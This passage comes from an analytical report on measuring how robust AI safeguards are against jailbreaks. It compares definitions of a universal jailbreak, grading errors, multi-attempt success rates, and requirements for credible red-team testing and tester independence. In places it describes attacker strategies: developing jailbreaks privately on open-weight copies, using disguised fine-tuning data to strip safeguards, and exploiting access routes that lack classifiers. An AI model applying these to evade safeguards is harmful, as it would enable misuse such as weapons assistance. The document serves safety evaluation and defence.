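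Hours of effort are not a useful measure when the attackers are AI models, because a thousand copies of a model can do 1,000 hours of work every hour. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers attacking models trained through trial and error, and jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems. An attacker can do much of that search on a private copy of an open-weight model, where the target system's developer can't see it, and try the real system only at the end.

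Extrapolating from a short test is risky too. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), one attack on a defended Llama model succeeded on 4.7% of harmful tasks with a single try and on 67% within 100 tries. The researchers fitted a curve to predict the success rate with more tries, but it didn't match their measurements, so they drew no conclusion beyond 100. Clymer and colleagues' method depends on a similar extrapolation, which is a good reason to keep measuring after release.

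Updates can raise or lower the rate at which testers find jailbreaks. A repair removes a known weakness, but a new model or a narrower safety margin may add others. Strictly speaking, hours of testing without a successful jailbreak count only for the version tested, so a developer that changes its classifiers every few weeks accumulates few such hours on any one version.

Testers can learn more from attacks that sometimes succeed. Shah and colleagues suggest loosening the safeguards' thresholds during a test to make up for the extra effort a real attacker might make. If testers break a weakened version after 50 hours and a somewhat stronger one after 400, the developer has at least measured a trend. Counting individual requests, as Clymer and colleagues do, also helps, because a red-teamer who never finds a universal jailbreak still produces a curve of successful requests against effort.

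### How the definition changes the verdict

A clean result also depends on what the testers would have counted as a find.

| Who defines it | What counts as a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | An automatic or trivially easy way to turn any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give |
| Anthropic, 2025 tests | One method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions, or all eight in the public demonstration |
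| Anthropic, Fable 5 | A method that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 bounty | A single prompt that gets answers to all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation |
| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | A fixed combination of techniques that succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain |

FAR.AI would probably call a fixed jailbreak method universal if it worked on 80% of harmful chemistry requests and got about 60% of the harmful detail. If each request succeeded independently, that method would have only a 17% chance of passing all eight questions in Anthropic's demonstration, an 11% chance of passing all ten in the earlier test, and a 33% chance of passing all five of OpenAI's. It would not meet Clymer and colleagues' definition, because its answers are worse than an unrestricted model's. It might still be very useful to someone who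 wanted to make a chemical weapon.

The method for grading answers can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and graded the answers in several ways. A keyword check counted 96.0% of attacks that used languages with little training data as successful, while an AI grader following the StrongREJECT benchmark's instructions counted 2.7%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

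Strict grading can hide real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues' automated graders missed 33% of the biology answers that human reviewers judged successful. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It probably isn't the full explanation, because FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the graders missed 27% of successes. The 33% figure also comes from only 60 answers. Still, the grading errors make the biology result weaker evidence of good safeguards than it first appears.

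Results also depend on how many tries an attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety test results for new models, reports the chance that a jailbreak works on one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably related, so the true figure could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the one-attempt score alone. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how safeguard failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

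### What a convincing test would cover

A test strong enough to support a release would have to meet at least seven requirements. No current test meets all of them.

| Requirement | Closest current practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system as deployed | FAR.AI attacked the models through their public APIs, and Anthropic's private bounty targeted Fable 5 itself | The public bounty used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 |
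| Every access route | Google DeepMind's plan covers fine-tuning as well as ordinary requests | The main results for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra give no separate figures for cloud resellers or fine-tuning |
| Long agent tasks | AISI and Anthropic both tested them on Fable 5 | Most of Anthropic's tasks were simple, and FAR.AI tested only chat |
| Attackers with full information | OpenAI's automated attackers could read GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies | Outside firms had less access, and bounty participants less still |
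| Independent testers who are free to publish | FAR.AI chose its own methods and named the models | It had only a customer's view of the safeguards |
| A failure threshold fixed beforehand | FAR.AI's 75% rule and the prize rules of the bounties | The public cases for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra give no result that would have stopped the release |
| Retesting after changes | The US testing body CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July repair, and Gray Swan tests new releases | The published summary of CAISI's work has no success rates |

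Robustness testing should pay more attention to the different ways customers can access a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Shah and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can remove safeguards even when the data looks harmless, and that attackers can disguise harmful data. Cloud resellers may also log less than the developer does.

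A route can also lack a safeguard by accident. No amount of red-teaming on Anthropic's public product would have exposed the missing biology classifiers on its contractors' traffic. An easy precaution would be to send every route a daily test request that the classifiers should block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

Setting a threshold before the test matters because results are easy to reinterpret afterwards. Anthropic decided only after the test that Trajectory Labs' 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1 involved nothing its rules forbid. That may well have been right, but nobody would have to take Anthropic's word for it if the company had written down in advance how it would treat a harmful task split into permitted steps. With the invented numbers above, the rule could be as simple as "don't release if evasion takes less than 2.6 hours per request".

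Developers usually retest when they change something. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that outside events, such as the discovery of a new way to get around safeguards, should also prompt new tests. Otherwise an unchanged model could become much easier to attack without its developer noticing. Replaying old jailbreaks isn't enough, because the developer may have trained the safeguards on them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for a similar reason.

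### Access and independence

It is hard to give testers both full information and freedom to publish, because they usually need the developer's permission to see inside the safeguards. That access is valuable. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic showed government testers its classifiers' scores as they worked, which let them refine their attacks. Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

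But AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the findings could end the collaboration. techUK (2024), a British trade association, also explained that the institute would release only selected results and keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It added that AISI doesn't intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". A company that cites an AISI test as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than the institute does.

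Financial incentives can also affect testers. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to hold no shares in the developer and to earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards. They would also drop contractors who perform much worse than the others. These measures address testers who don't try hard enough, but not firms that soften a report to win the next contract. Gray Swan runs bounties with Anthropic and also publishes scores for models from Anthropic and its competitors. Readers need to know about relationships like this, although it doesn't show that Gray Swan's scores are biased.

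One way to reduce the conflict is to agree on access rules before any particular test. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to work out how to give outsiders secure access to leading models. Google supported the project. Smart Thinking published recommendations on the same subject, including standard levels of access, from a customer's view to full inspection, and security controls such as time limits. With standard levels, readers could at least tell how much a tester had been able to see.

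Until such rules exist, developers could use one kind of tester to check the other. Testers with full access would estimate how long an ordinary attacker would need to break the safeguards, and the developer would publish that estimate before release. Outsiders with no contract would then try to break the safeguards faster. If they succeeded in much less time, the safety case would be wrong, and the developer would have to repair the safeguards or restrict access.
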